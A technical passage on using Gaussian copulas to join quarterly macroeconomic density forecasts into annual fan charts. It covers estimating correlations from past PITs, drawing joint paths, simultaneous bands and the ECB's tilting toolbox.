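Some forecasters take their marginals from surveys such as the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which panelists assign probabilities to ranges of US GDP growth and inflation. Their answers refer to the current calendar year and the next one, so the horizon shrinks each quarter until a new year begins. These fixed-event forecasts do not fit into a column of the PIT table, where every entry must have the same horizon.

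Ganics and colleagues convert them into a density for growth over four quarters, counted from the quarter before the survey. They average the panelists' probabilities and fit a normal or skew-t distribution to the cumulative totals. They then mix the two years:

G(y) = w_q F₀(y) + (1 − w_q) F₁(y)

Here F₀ is the cumulative distribution for the current year, F₁ is the one for the next year, and q is the quarter of the survey. A simple rule sets the current year's weight, w_q, to (5 − q)/4, so it falls from 1 in the first quarter to 1/4 in the fourth. Ganics and colleagues instead choose weights that bring the PITs of the mixture as close to uniform as possible, with extra emphasis on the tails. With 25 years of data, estimating a separate weight for each quarter would leave only 25 observations per weight, so they use w_q = exp(θ₁q + θ₂q²), which has only two parameters.

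The estimated weights differ considerably from the calendar rule. For inflation, the current-year density gets almost all the weight in every quarter because the next-year density is badly miscalibrated. For both growth and inflation, the mixtures were well calibrated on later outcomes and competitive with a vector autoregression and with densities built from past forecast errors. The skew-t did little better than the normal on average. When the densities for the two years differ greatly, the mixture can have two peaks, as it did for GDP growth in the second quarter of 2009. Ganics and colleagues caution that the panelists might not have given a two-peaked answer if asked directly about the next four quarters.

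Conversion is worthwhile because the original survey densities have a poor record. Rossi and Sekhposyan tested the densities for 1981 to 2011 and rejected correct calibration for both output growth and inflation once they allowed for serial correlation. The densities gave too much probability to extreme outcomes. The survey's variables, ranges and years covered have also changed, and *Survey design and professional forecasters* (Knüppel and Pavlova, 2026) examines how the survey's design relates to the uncertainty it records. A change of questionnaire could shift the PITs at all horizons at once, a kind of break that inflates R.

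Survey densities suit the copula method best when the survey asks about several fixed horizons. Mixing two annual densities can produce densities for other horizons, but each would contain little separate information about its own quarter. A user who wants annual-average growth for the current or next calendar year doesn't need a copula, since the US survey already asks for that.

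## Estimating the copula correlations from past PITs

Mogliani and Odendahl estimate R from the completed table of PITs by correlating every pair of columns and putting the results in a matrix with ones on the diagonal. A forecaster who does the same has to decide which PITs to pair, which measure of correlation to use, and how much to trust an estimate from a few dozen rows.

### Pairing by forecast origin

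The correlation between two horizons must come from PITs in the same row, which belong to forecasts made at the same date. It is easy to pair PITs by target date by mistake, especially if a database files each forecast under its target quarter. Two forecasts of the same quarter are compared with the same outcome, so they tend to miss in the same direction even when errors from the same forecast date are unrelated across horizons.

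In a first-order autoregression with ρ = 0.5, the errors one and two quarters ahead from the same origin have a correlation of 0.45, but pairing by target date gives 0.89. With ρ = 0 the correct correlation is zero, but pairing by target date gives exactly 1 because both errors are then the same shock. In general, pairing by target date gives √(Vⱼ/Vₕ), which omits the factor ρʰ⁻ʲ from the correct correlation. With ρ = 0.5, using these values in R would give the four-quarter sum a variance of 18.5 instead of 9.83, a larger error than under the independence benchmark.

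Mogliani and Odendahl use only complete rows, so with T origins and H horizons the last usable row is T − H. Their training sample for the December 1985 forecast of US inflation in 1986 therefore runs from December 1974 to December 1984. In a four-quarter table, two of the incomplete rows could also be used to estimate the correlation between the first two horizons. But two extra rows are not worth the risk, because correlations estimated from different sets of rows may be inconsistent with each other.

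### Estimators for a single correlation

The entries of R are correlations between normal scores, so the most direct estimator is the ordinary correlation of the scores in columns j and h:

r = Σ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)(zₕ − z̄ₕ) / √[Σ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)² × Σ(zₕ − z̄ₕ)²]

The sums run over forecast origins, and z is either Φ⁻¹(PIT) or Φ⁻¹(rank/(n + 1)), where n is the number of rows. *Semiparametrically Efficient Estimation of Constrained Euclidean Parameters* (2015) shows that the rank version is efficient in the Gaussian copula model, meaning that in large samples no estimator that leaves the marginal distributions unspecified is more precise.

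Spearman's correlation, ρₛ, is the ordinary correlation of the ranks. It needs a conversion to become an entry of R:

r = 2 sin(πρₛ/6)

Kendall's tau compares origins two at a time. A pair of origins is concordant if the one with the higher PIT at horizon j also has the higher PIT at horizon h, and τ is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant ones. Its conversion is

r = sin(πτ/2)

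Both formulas hold for any marginal distributions as long as the copula is Gaussian, because ranks do not depend on the marginals. *High Dimensional Semiparametric Gaussian Copula Graphical Models* (2012) traces them to work by Kendall in 1948 and Kruskal in 1958. *The Nonparanormal SKEPTIC* (2012) prints the second with an extra factor of 2, which must be a misprint, since τ = 1 would then give a correlation of 2.

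The three complete rows of the invented table are far too few for a real estimate, but they show the arithmetic. The PITs are 0.27, 0.22 and 0.40 one quarter ahead, and 0.16, 0.38 and 0.47 two quarters ahead. Their normal scores have a correlation of 0.45. The ranks are 2, 1, 3 and 1, 2, 3, so ρₛ is 0.5, which converts to a copula correlation of 0.52. Two of the three pairs of origins are concordant and one is discordant, so τ is 1/3, which converts to 0.50.

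The rank measures lose a little precision. According to *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018), their efficiency with normal data is about 90% when the correlation is near zero and falls as the correlation approaches 1, but stays above 70%. At 90% efficiency, Spearman's correlation from 100 rows is about as precise as the normal-score correlation from 90.

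Converted rank correlations are less sensitive to extreme rows than normal-score correlations. Suppose 31 ordinary rows give a correlation of 0.45 by either method, and one more row has a PIT of 0.005 at one horizon and 0.995 at the next, as a forecast made just before the 2020 lockdowns might. The normal-score estimate falls to 0.20 and the converted Spearman estimate to 0.32. A collapse and rebound like this affects several rows, at a different pair of horizons in each. A forecaster whose record includes such an episode should estimate R with and without it.

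### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood chooses the R that makes the whole table of scores most probable. The log density of the Gaussian copula for one row z of normal scores is

−½ log det R − ½ z′(R⁻¹ − I)z

where det R is the determinant of R and I is the identity matrix. The forecaster adds this up over all rows and searches numerically for the best R. This treats the PITs as exactly uniform, so that every column of scores has a true mean of 0 and variance of 1. If two columns happen to have exactly that mean and variance in the sample, the maximum-likelihood estimate for the pair is the same as the normal-score correlation.

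If the densities are calibrated, maximum likelihood with the score variances fixed at one is slightly more precise than the normal-score correlation. For r = 0.45 and 50 independent rows, its standard error is 0.10, compared with 0.11. But if every density is 20% too narrow, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, and with a true correlation of 0.45 the maximum likelihood estimate converges to about 0.35. The normal-score and rank-based estimates still converge to 0.45. Few macroeconomic densities are calibrated well enough to justify risking this bias for the small gain in precision.

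In the copula literature, "full maximum likelihood" often means estimating the marginals and the copula jointly, not just the copula. *Neural Inference Functions for Margins for Time Series Copula Models* (Fynn, Gunawan and Zammit-Mangion, 2026) describes the usual shortcut, which is to fit the marginals first and then fit the copula with those marginals held fixed. A forecaster who takes the densities as given does only the second step.

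### The rank correlation as an approximation

*Density forecast transformations* puts the rank correlation into R without converting it, and states that this is the maximum-likelihood estimator. It is only an approximation. The paper's own formula for the correlation between two PITs, written in terms of the correlation r between the normal forecast errors, is

(6/π) arcsin(r/2)

This is the Spearman conversion solved for ρₛ. Except when r is −1, 0 or 1, ρₛ is closer to zero than r, so the unconverted estimate remains slightly too close to zero even with unlimited data.

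The gap between the rank correlation and r is largest, at 0.018, when r is about 0.59. At r = 0.45 the rank correlation is 0.433, a gap of 0.017. The sampling error with 50 independent rows is 0.11, nearly seven times as large. In the four-quarter example with ρ = 0.5, using unconverted rank correlations lowers the variance of the sum from 9.83 to 9.64, which makes its standard deviation 1% too small. That is too little to change a risk assessment, and Mogliani and Odendahl's results would hardly move. But the conversion takes one line of code and removes an error that is always toward zero.

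### Checking that R is valid

A correlation matrix must be positive definite, meaning that every weighted sum of the scores has a positive variance. Otherwise, software for drawing from a multivariate normal distribution will usually fail. *Spatial Sign Correlation* (2014) points out that normal-score correlations computed from complete rows never imply a negative variance, because they form an ordinary correlation matrix of transformed data. The same is true of unconverted Spearman correlations.

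The conversion can turn a valid correlation matrix into an invalid one because it changes each entry separately. For example, Spearman correlations of 0.7, 0.7 and 0 between three horizons form a valid matrix, but they convert to 0.717, 0.717 and 0, which form an invalid matrix because its determinant is negative (−0.03). This is most likely when neighbouring horizons are almost perfectly correlated, as with monthly forecasts of year-on-year inflation. The table of PITs also needs more rows than horizons, or some weighted sum of its columns will have no variance.

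R can be checked by computing its eigenvalues, which must all be positive. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common repair, which raises any eigenvalue below 0.000001 to that value, rebuilds the matrix and rescales it so that the diagonal is 1 again. If the repair changes the correlations noticeably, the record is probably too short for the number of horizons.

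### Sampling error and the number of correlations

One drawback of the method, according to the workshop slides, is that it needs a long enough record of past forecasts to estimate the correlations reliably. With n independent rows, the standard error of a normal-score correlation is about (1 − r²)/√n. For r = 0.45, it is 0.14 with the 32 rows that Mogliani and Odendahl have for their first annual forecast of US GDP, and 0.07 with their 121 rows for inflation. They report correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 between adjacent quarters of GDP growth. An estimate of 0.55 from 32 independent rows has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.75.

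The number of correlations grows roughly with the square of the number of horizons, from 6 for four quarters to 66 for twelve months. In an exercise with pairs of US monthly series, Mogliani and Odendahl estimate 66 correlations from a calibration sample of 60 months minus the horizon, which leaves 48 rows at twelve months.

Such a short record also distorts summaries of R. Mogliani and Odendahl use the determinant to measure how persistent a series is, since it equals 1 when all horizons are independent and 0 when they are perfectly correlated. But random correlations in a small sample lower the determinant. Even when the horizons are independent, the determinant of the estimated matrix averages 0.82 for 4 horizons and 32 independent rows, and only 0.22 for 12 horizons and 48 rows. Mogliani and Odendahl find small determinants for most of their monthly series and conclude that persistence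 is high. This conclusion is safe because they forecast cumulative growth, in which every shock carries over to all later horizons. For month-on-month growth, a determinant of 0.22 would not be evidence of persistence.

### Overlapping horizons

The rows of the table are not independent, because forecasts from neighbouring origins share most of their shocks. Neighbouring rows also contain overlapping evidence about dependence. For example, the second and third quarters of 2025 are horizons 2 and 3 for forecasts made at the end of 2024, and horizons 1 and 2 for forecasts made a quarter later.

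In the autoregression with ρ = 0.5, overlap only slightly reduces the precision of each estimated correlation. Fifty overlapping rows estimate the correlation between the third and fourth horizons about as precisely as 40 independent ones. But the errors in the six estimates tend to have the same sign, and the variance of the four-quarter sum depends on all six correlations. Fifty overlapping rows therefore estimate that variance only about as precisely as 27 independent ones.

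The next table shows how this affects the standard deviation of the four-quarter sum, assuming normal-score correlations and correct marginals. The figures are large-sample approximations, so those for 25 rows are rough.

| Rows in the training sample | Standard error of one correlation of 0.45, independent rows | Typical error in the sum's standard deviation, ρ = 0.5 | Same, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
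| 25 | 0.16 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.11 | 8% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 5% | 9% |
| 200 | 0.06 | 4% | 6% |
| Independence benchmark | none | 30% too low | 7% too low |

With ρ = 0.5, even 25 rows give a much better standard deviation than assuming independence. With ρ = 0.1, the forecaster needs roughly 150 rows, or nearly 40 years of quarterly forecasts, before estimating the correlations gives a smaller error than ignoring them. This is consistent with the main simulation in *Density forecast transformations*, where the copula forecasts did slightly worse than the benchmark at the lowest persistence.

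Overlap is more severe for year-on-year inflation. The outcomes of the 121 monthly origins in the first inflation sample span 132 months, which contain only 11 separate years, so the (1 − r²)/√n formula can greatly understate the standard error. A block bootstrap gives a more realistic range. The forecaster draws random blocks of consecutive rows, each at least as long as the longest horizon, joins them into a new table and re-estimates R. Repeating this many times shows how much the annual density changes.

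### Rolling windows, shrinkage and simpler structures

A forecaster with a long record must also decide how much of it to use. Mogliani and Odendahl estimate the inflation correlations from a rolling window of about ten years, dropping the oldest year of forecast origins each time they add a new one. An expanding window uses the whole record, which reduces sampling error but gives the 1970s the same influence as the latest decade. Both approaches hold R constant within the window, and letting it change requires a model of time-varying correlations.

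Shrinkage reduces sampling error by pulling the estimate towards a simpler matrix R₀:

R* = (1 − λ)R̂ + λR₀

where R̂ is the estimate and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If R₀ is positive definite, so is R* for any λ above 0, provided R̂ has no negative eigenvalues. The identity matrix is the standard choice for R₀, but here it is the independence benchmark, so shrinking towards it brings back part of the error that the copula is meant to remove. With ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the four-quarter sum would be 5% too low on average. Neither Mogliani and Odendahl nor Choi and colleagues shrink their estimates.

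A better target is a matrix in which correlations shrink as the horizons get further apart, and a forecaster with very few rows could use such a matrix on its own. Baron and colleagues use a shortcut that sets each correlation to ρ raised to the distance between the horizons. It has one parameter and needs no past forecasts, since ρ comes from the history of the series.

Choi and colleagues tested the same structure on 14 forecasting tasks, three of them macroeconomic, with forecasts from three pretrained models. They estimated ρ from ranked historical data and left the marginal forecasts unchanged. This improved a score that measures dependence across horizons by about 20% over independent draws. A fixed, high value of ρ achieved much of the same gain, and the comparison did not establish that estimating ρ was better than fixing it. This is encouraging for forecasters with short records,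 although most of the tasks involved data such as weather, electricity and COVID-19 cases.

Taking ρ from the series works less well when the series is a moving sum. If monthly price changes were independent, year-on-year inflation would still have an autocorrelation of 11/12, or 0.92, because consecutive rates share eleven months. The formula would then give a correlation of 0.92 between every pair of neighbouring horizons, but the correct correlation between forecast errors would be 0.71 for the first two months and 0.96 for the last two.

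A forecaster can also use past PITs to estimate a restricted R. *Semiparametric Gaussian copula models* (2013) covers estimation when all the entries depend on a few parameters, which would include the exact autoregressive formula ρʰ⁻ʲ√(Vⱼ/Vₕ). If all the correlations are equal, the efficient estimate is the average of the pairwise normal-score correlations, according to *Semiparametrically Efficient Estimation of Euclidean Parameters under Equality Constraints* (2016). By analogy, a forecaster could average the correlations for each distance between horizons, which leaves 3 correlations instead of 6 for four quarters and 11 instead of 66 for twelve months. The gain in precision is smaller than those counts suggest, because neighbouring rows contain much of the same information.

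Fynn and colleagues model dependence between different series with a factor structure, in which a few common factors generate all the correlations. This structure is less suited to dependence across horizons, because a single factor cannot reproduce correlations that fall steadily as the horizons get further apart, even in the four-quarter autoregression.

### Experiments with the size of the training sample

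Two simulation exercises test how many rows of past PITs the copula needs. In the first, from *Density forecast transformations*, Mogliani and Odendahl generate quarterly growth from its own previous value, with a coefficient of 0.4, and from a persistent predictor that the forecaster's model leaves out. They estimate R from 25, 50, 100 or 200 quarters of PITs and the forecasting regressions from 100, 200 or 400 quarters, and simulate each combination 1,000 times. The copula's percentage gain over the benchmark is fairly stable across these sample sizes, for annual-average growth both one and three years ahead. Larger PIT samples help slightly, mainly from 25 to 50 quarters, but the differences are often within simulation error. They conclude that a moderate PIT sample is enough.

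The scores they use could hardly have given a different result. In the slides, using the copula improves the CRPS by only 1 to 3% at this persistence with 50 training quarters, so a better or worse estimate of R can change the score by only a fraction of that.

The second exercise, in a box in the paper by Chahad and colleagues, uses a stricter measure and shows a larger effect. Growth follows a process that depends on its last four values, the forecaster has 100 quarters of data for the regressions, and the training sample has either 20 or 40 quarters. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the true density to the forecast density, which is zero when they are identical. A normal forecast with the right mean but half the right variance, like the independence benchmark in the four-quarter example with ρ = 0.5, has a divergence of 0.15.

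The table gives the median divergence for annual-average growth in each of the next three years. Lower is better.

| Shocks | Method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Benchmark | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| | Copula, 20 quarters | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| | Copula, 40 quarters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Skew-normal | Benchmark | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| | Copula, 20 quarters | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
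| | Copula, 40 quarters | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Skew-t | Benchmark | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| | Copula, 20 quarters | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| | Copula, 40 quarters | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The copula has the lower median in every case, even with 20 quarters. For first-year growth, 20 quarters are enough to get most of the improvement. For third-year growth with normal shocks, they give less than a third of it, and the difference from the benchmark (0.19 against 0.24) is small relative to the standard error of 0.03 on each figure. First-year growth depends on four horizons and 6 correlations, while third-year growth depends on seven horizons and 21 correlations. Twenty consecutive origins with horizons of up to twelve quarters also contain fewer than three separate three-year periods.

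The exercise used 60 simulations according to the text and 100 according to the note under the table, and either is few for comparing medians. The two results are still compatible, since the smallest training sample did worst in both. A forecaster who wants only next year's growth can probably manage with 25 to 30 quarters of PITs if growth is reasonably persistent. For the second and third years, 40 quarters seems closer to the minimum, and with fewer than that it is worth comparing a one-parameter structure with the full matrix.

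## Drawing joint paths and building the fan chart

A forecaster who has the current quarterly densities and an estimate of R can simulate whole paths for the coming quarters. Mogliani and Odendahl use the standard recipe for a Gaussian copula:

1. Split R into PP′, where P is a matrix with zeros above its diagonal. P is called the Cholesky factor, and statistical software computes it in one command.
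2. Draw one independent standard normal number per horizon, stack these numbers in a vector X, and compute Z = PX. Each entry of Z is still standard normal, but the entries now have the correlations in R.
3. Turn each entry into a cumulative probability, Uₕ = Φ(Zₕ).
4. Find the growth rate at which the forecast for horizon h reaches that probability, Yₕ = Gₕ⁻¹(Uₕ).

The growth rates from step 4 form one path, and repeating steps 2 to 4 several thousand times approximates the joint density. Jordà, Knüppel and Marcellino (2012), in *Empirical Simultaneous Prediction Regions for Path-Forecasts*, interpret the Cholesky factor as a projection of each horizon's forecast error on the errors at earlier horizons. Each score in Z therefore depends partly on the earlier quarters of the same path and partly on a new random draw.

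*Density forecast transformations* prints G in step 4 where it should print the inverse of G. G turns a growth rate into a probability, so applying it to U as printed gives a number between 0 and 1, and simulated growth would never be negative or exceed 1%. Comparing the percentiles of the simulated values at each horizon with those of the original density for that horizon catches this and most other coding errors, because the two sets should match.

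The way to compute the inverse CDF depends on the marginal. If the marginal is 99 predicted percentiles joined by straight lines, U = 0.394 gives the value four tenths of the way from the 39th percentile to the 40th. A skew-t distribution has no simple formula for the inverse CDF, so software computes it numerically.

### One draw for two quarters

This example uses the autoregression with ρ = 0.5 again, with numbers that resemble GDP growth. Long-run growth is 0.4% a quarter, the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and growth in the latest quarter was also 0.4%. The density for every future quarter then has a mean of 0.4%. The standard deviations one to four quarters ahead are 0.50, 0.56, 0.57 and 0.58 percentage points.

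The correlation between the first two horizons is 0.447. The first row of P is (1, 0) and the second is (0.447, 0.894), where 0.894 is √(1 − 0.447²). Suppose the random number generator produces −1.20 and 0.30. The second score is then 0.447 × (−1.20) + 0.894 × 0.30 = −0.27.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Second quarter under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal draw, X | −1.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
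| Score, Z | −1.20 | −0.27 | 0.30 |
| Cumulative probability, U | 0.115 | 0.394 | 0.618 |
| Growth | −0.20% | 0.25% | 0.57% |

The same random numbers give a weak second quarter with the copula and a strong one without it, because the copula carries part of the first quarter's weakness into the second. Steps 3 and 4 matter when the densities are skewed. With normal densities they cancel out, and growth is the mean plus Z standard deviations.

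### Weights for annual growth

Each simulated path gives one value of the quantity the forecaster wants. The weights given earlier for annual-average growth follow a general rule. If a long period contains m short ones, growth in the long period's average is approximately a weighted sum of 2m − 1 short-period growth rates, with weights that rise from 1/m to 1 and fall back to 1/m.

| Target | Forecasts used | Weights, in date order |
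|---|---|---|
| Quarterly growth, two quarters ahead | Month-on-month rates, months 2 to 6 | 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3, 1/3 |
| Year-on-year growth, four quarters ahead | Quarterly rates, quarters 1 to 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Annual-average growth, coming year | Quarterly rates, quarters 1 to 4 | 1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/4, plus three observed quarters at 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 |
| Annual-average growth, year after | Quarterly rates, quarters 2 to 8 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
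| Annual-average inflation, coming year | Year-on-year rates, months 1 to 12 | 1/12 each |

Observed quarters enter as constants. Suppose growth was 0.8%, 0.6% and 0.4% in the last three quarters of the old year. They contribute ¼ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.6 + ¾ × 0.4 = 0.8 percentage points to growth in the new year, and the forecaster adds this number to every draw. If the path in the table above continues with 0.3% and 0.5%, annual-average growth on that path is

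0.8 − 0.20 + ¾ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.30 + ¼ × 0.50 = 1.06%

On the same path, year-on-year growth in the fourth quarter is 0.85%.

As the year goes on, more terms become constants and the copula matters less. By midyear, only two forecast quarters remain, with weights of 1/2 and 1/4. Independent draws then understate the standard deviation of annual growth by 15%, compared with 27% at the start of the year. Treating past quarters as constants also ignores data revisions, so a forecaster using first estimates should expect the fan to be somewhat too narrow.

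For inflation, Mogliani and Odendahl start from simulated year-on-year rates, recover the month-on-month rates from them, and apply the triangular weights, which cover 23 rates when the data are monthly. Averaging the twelve year-on-year rates directly gives the same answer, because each is a sum of twelve monthly rates and the average of these overlapping sums has exactly the triangular weights.

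The weights are an approximation that works well for ordinary growth rates. With growth of 0.4% in all four new quarters, they give 1.80% for the year, while compounding the rates into levels of GDP and comparing the annual averages gives 1.81%. The approximation is poor for very large movements. In the data that Chahad and colleagues use, euro-area GDP fell by 11.5% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by 12.4% in the third. Adding the two rates gives a net gain of 0.9%, but GDP was 0.5% lower than in the first quarter. Compounding each path takes very little computing time, so there is little reason not to do it.

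### Reading off the annual fan

To build the annual fan chart, the forecaster sorts the simulated annual growth rates and reads off percentiles. With 10,000 paths, the 5th percentile is the 500th smallest value. The next table compares the result for the running example with the chart from independent draws. The figures come from the exact formulas, and a large simulation would reproduce them.

| | 5th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th | 95th |
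|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coming year, copula | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Coming year, independent | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Year after, copula | −0.8% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Year after, independent | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.2% |

The chance that GDP shrinks in the second year is 14% with the copula and 5% with independent draws. That difference would matter to a finance ministry planning for a bad year.

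Simulation noise gives the 5th percentile for the coming year a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points with 10,000 paths and about 0.07 with 1,000. Using the same random numbers X for both versions, as in the two-quarter example, removes much of this noise from the comparison.

Mogliani and Odendahl show similar pictures for real forecasts. With the copula, their annual densities for US inflation in 2001 and 2011 have fatter tails and more asymmetry than the independent version, which gave the actual outcome zero probability in both years. This can happen because an extreme annual average requires errors in the same direction in most months, and twelve independent draws almost never produce that. For US GDP growth in 2008, the copula again gave a wider lower tail. They chose these years as illustrations, so the full evaluation samples are a better guide to how often the copula helps.

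### Events that span several quarters

Some events cannot be defined by a weighted sum of values across horizons. A common definition of a recession, for example, is two consecutive quarters of falling output. Akram, Binning and Maih (2016), in *Joint Prediction Bands for Macroeconomic Risk Management*, estimate the probability of such an event as the share of simulated paths on which it happens. They drew 200,000 paths from a model of the US economy, and the interest rate stayed above 1% from the second quarter of 2016 to the first quarter of 2018 on 60,581 of them, a probability of 30%. Their model generates paths directly, but the method works equally well with paths from a copula.

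Suppose each of two consecutive quarters has a 20% chance of negative growth. If growth in the two quarters is independent, the chance that both are negative is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. With a correlation of 0.447, it is 8.1%, so a negative first quarter raises the chance of a negative second quarter from 20% to 41%.

Positive dependence lowers the chance of at least one negative quarter from 36% to 32%, because negative quarters tend to occur together. A forecaster who ignores dependence would therefore slightly overstate that chance and greatly understate the chance of a recession.

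### Conditioning on the first quarters

A joint density can also be updated when the first quarter's figure comes out, or used to work out what a bad first quarter would mean for the rest of the year. Mantoan (2021), in *Combining, Evaluating and Constraining Predictive Distributions*, splits the density of a path into the marginal density for the first quarter and a conditional density for each later quarter given the earlier ones. Mantoan notes that readers of the Bank of England's fan charts cannot update the forecasts this way because the Bank does not publish the dependence between horizons.

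A copula makes conditional draws easy. The forecaster converts the known growth rate into its score, fixes the first entry of X at that value, and draws the remaining entries as before. Every path then begins with the known growth rate, because the first row of P puts weight only on the first entry of X.

If growth in the first quarter of the running example is −0.2%, its score is −1.2. The second quarter's score is then normally distributed with a mean of −0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.89. The median forecast for the second quarter falls from 0.4% to 0.1%, and the chance of negative growth rises from 24% to 42%. The forecast for annual-average growth falls from 1.8% to 0.9%. Under independence it would fall only to 1.2%, because the weak first quarter would lower the average without changing the forecasts for later quarters.

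To condition on a range, such as any negative first quarter, instead of a single value, the forecaster keeps only the paths that meet the condition. In this example, about 21% of paths qualify, or roughly 2,100 of 10,000.

This update uses only the growth figure and a fixed R. By the time the figure is out, the predictors in the regressions have usually changed too, so re-estimating the forecast is generally better. The copula also cannot condition on other variables, because R covers only the horizons of one series. To do that, *Fan charts 2.0* (Sokol, 2021) adds assumed future values of other variables to the quantile regression. In its application to euro-area house prices, a scenario with higher unemployment and real interest rates gave a wider, less skewed fan with a lower median.

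### Bands for single dates and bands for whole paths

A 90% band on a fan chart should contain the outcome at any one date 90% of the time. It contains the whole path less often, since the path has to stay inside at every date. Jordà and colleagues give the example of six independent 95% intervals, which contain all six outcomes only 73.5% of the time. Wolf and Wunderli (2012) note in *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions* that when outcomes are dependent across dates, the joint coverage for H periods typically lies between (1 − α)ᴴ and 1 − α, where 1 − α is the coverage at each date. In the running example, the 90% bands contain the entire four-quarter path about 69% of the time, against 66% if the quarters were independent.

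So a path that leaves the band once doesn't mean the forecast was bad, and a path that wanders isn't necessarily unusual. Akram and colleagues plot a simulated path that crosses all the date-by-date bands on their chart and at times leaves even the 68% band, although it is among the most central 10% of paths when judged as a whole.

A simultaneous band is one that contains the whole path with the stated probability. It is simple to build from joint draws:

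1. For each path, find the largest absolute score |Zₕ| over all horizons.
2. Sort the paths by this number, and let c be the value that 90% of them do not exceed.
3. At each horizon, draw the band from Gₕ⁻¹(Φ(−c)) to Gₕ⁻¹(Φ(c)).

This version uses the copula's own scores, so the band follows the skew of each quarterly density. Wolf and Wunderli also rank paths by their largest deviation but measure deviations in standard errors, as do Akram and colleagues, who then trace the outer edge of the paths they keep. For two independent normal variables and 95% coverage, c is 2.24 instead of the usual 1.96. In the four-quarter example with 90% coverage, c is about 2.19 instead of 1.64, so the band is a third wider and runs from roughly the 1.4th to the 98.6th percentile of each quarterly density. Percentiles that extreme depend heavily on how the forecaster filled in the tails.

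Requiring the path to stay inside the band at every date may be too strict for long horizons. Wolf and Wunderli also build bands that allow a small number of misses, for example two months out of 24. Ranking the paths by their third-largest score instead of their largest would give a band that allows two misses.

The same ranking can show how plausible a scenario is. Akram and colleagues compared two paths for the US economy, one with interest rates held at 4% for eight quarters and one with rates held at 6%. Their chart did not clearly separate the two, but ranked by largest deviation, the 4% scenario was farther from the centre than 54% of simulated paths and the 6% scenario was farther than 87%.

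The date-by-date band suits a reader who cares about inflation in one particular quarter, and the simultaneous band suits one who wants to know whether inflation might go above 4% at any time in the next two years. A chart should state which type of band it shows.

### Use at the European Central Bank

In an August 2026 occasional paper, Chahad and colleagues describe how Eurosystem staff use these steps to assess risks around the official projections. Their MATLAB toolbox, M@RX, is public on GitHub and combines a euro area database with quantile regressions, forecast evaluation, and the copula step.

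The official projection is a single path, which staff agree on using many models and a good deal of judgement. According to Sokol, central banks typically settle the central projection first and quantify the risks around it afterwards. The most likely outcome in the quantile regressions rarely matches the staff projection. To align each density with the staff projection while keeping the model's balance of risks, the toolbox "tilts" it. It searches for the skew-t distribution closest to the model's density, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, among those whose mode equals the staff projection and whose skewness equals that of the original density.

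Tilting can also change the density's width. In an extreme example in the paper, moving the mode from 3 to −1 while keeping the skewness made the density much wider. The extra width reflects disagreement between the model and the staff, so Chahad and colleagues recommend comparing the densities before and after tilting to see why uncertainty changed.

An older method, entropic tilting, keeps the simulated paths and reweights them so that their weighted average meets a target. Akram and colleagues use it to narrow fans that they consider implausibly wide. Because it reweights whole paths, it suits a joint density, whereas the skew-t method works on one distribution at a time.

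For calendar years, the toolbox first joins the quarterly densities with the copula and then tilts the annual density towards the staff's annual figure. The order matters when the densities are skewed because modes, unlike means, do not add up across quarters. An annual density built from quarterly densities with the right modes would generally peak somewhere other than the staff's annual projection. However, tilting last may leave the annual mean inconsistent with the quarterly means, and keeping them consistent was one of the reasons for using a copula.

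Chahad and colleagues tested tilting on more than 1,500 models of euro-area inflation, for forecasts from 2013 to 2022. Tilting improved the CRPS of the best models by about 5% one quarter ahead, and the score for the 90th percentile by about 10%. It made little difference four and eight quarters ahead, which they attribute partly to the large errors in the official inflation projections after the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine, since a tilted density inherits the errors of the projection it is centred on.

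The resulting annual charts show how the density for one calendar year changes from one projection round to the next. For inflation in 2022, the densities showed upside risks in every round from March 2021 to September 2022, and inflation exceeded the projections. For GDP growth in 2023, they showed downside risks as early as March 2021. Between 2017 and 2022, the annual densities for headline inflation predicted the direction of the projection error 60% to 75% of the time. For GDP growth, the figure was 78% two years ahead but only about 52% one and three years ahead.

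These hit rates probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the group selected its models partly for their ability to predict the direction of errors. Chahad and colleagues write that results would have been much weaker without that criterion. The hit rates are also weak evidence about the copula, since the direction of risk comes mainly from the skewness of the quarterly densities.

Estimating the copula also requires the first years of densities as a training sample, so the quarterly evaluation starts in 2013 and the annual one only in 2017. This suggests the earliest annual densities relied on about 16 quarters of PITs, fewer than the smaller of the two training samples in the group's simulation.

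## Choosing scores and tests for the comparison

The copula leaves the quarterly densities unchanged, so the copula forecast and the independence benchmark get the same score for any single quarter, apart from simulation noise. Averaging those scores over horizons does not distinguish the two forecasts either. The comparison needs a target that combines horizons, such as annual growth or the whole path.

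Scoring annual growth is valid even though the forecast is a distribution of paths. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) proves that a proper score stays proper when the forecast and outcome are transformed in the same way, for example into an annual average. Two versions of R that imply the same annual density get the same annual score even if their paths differ, which doesn't matter for a forecaster who publishes only annual growth.

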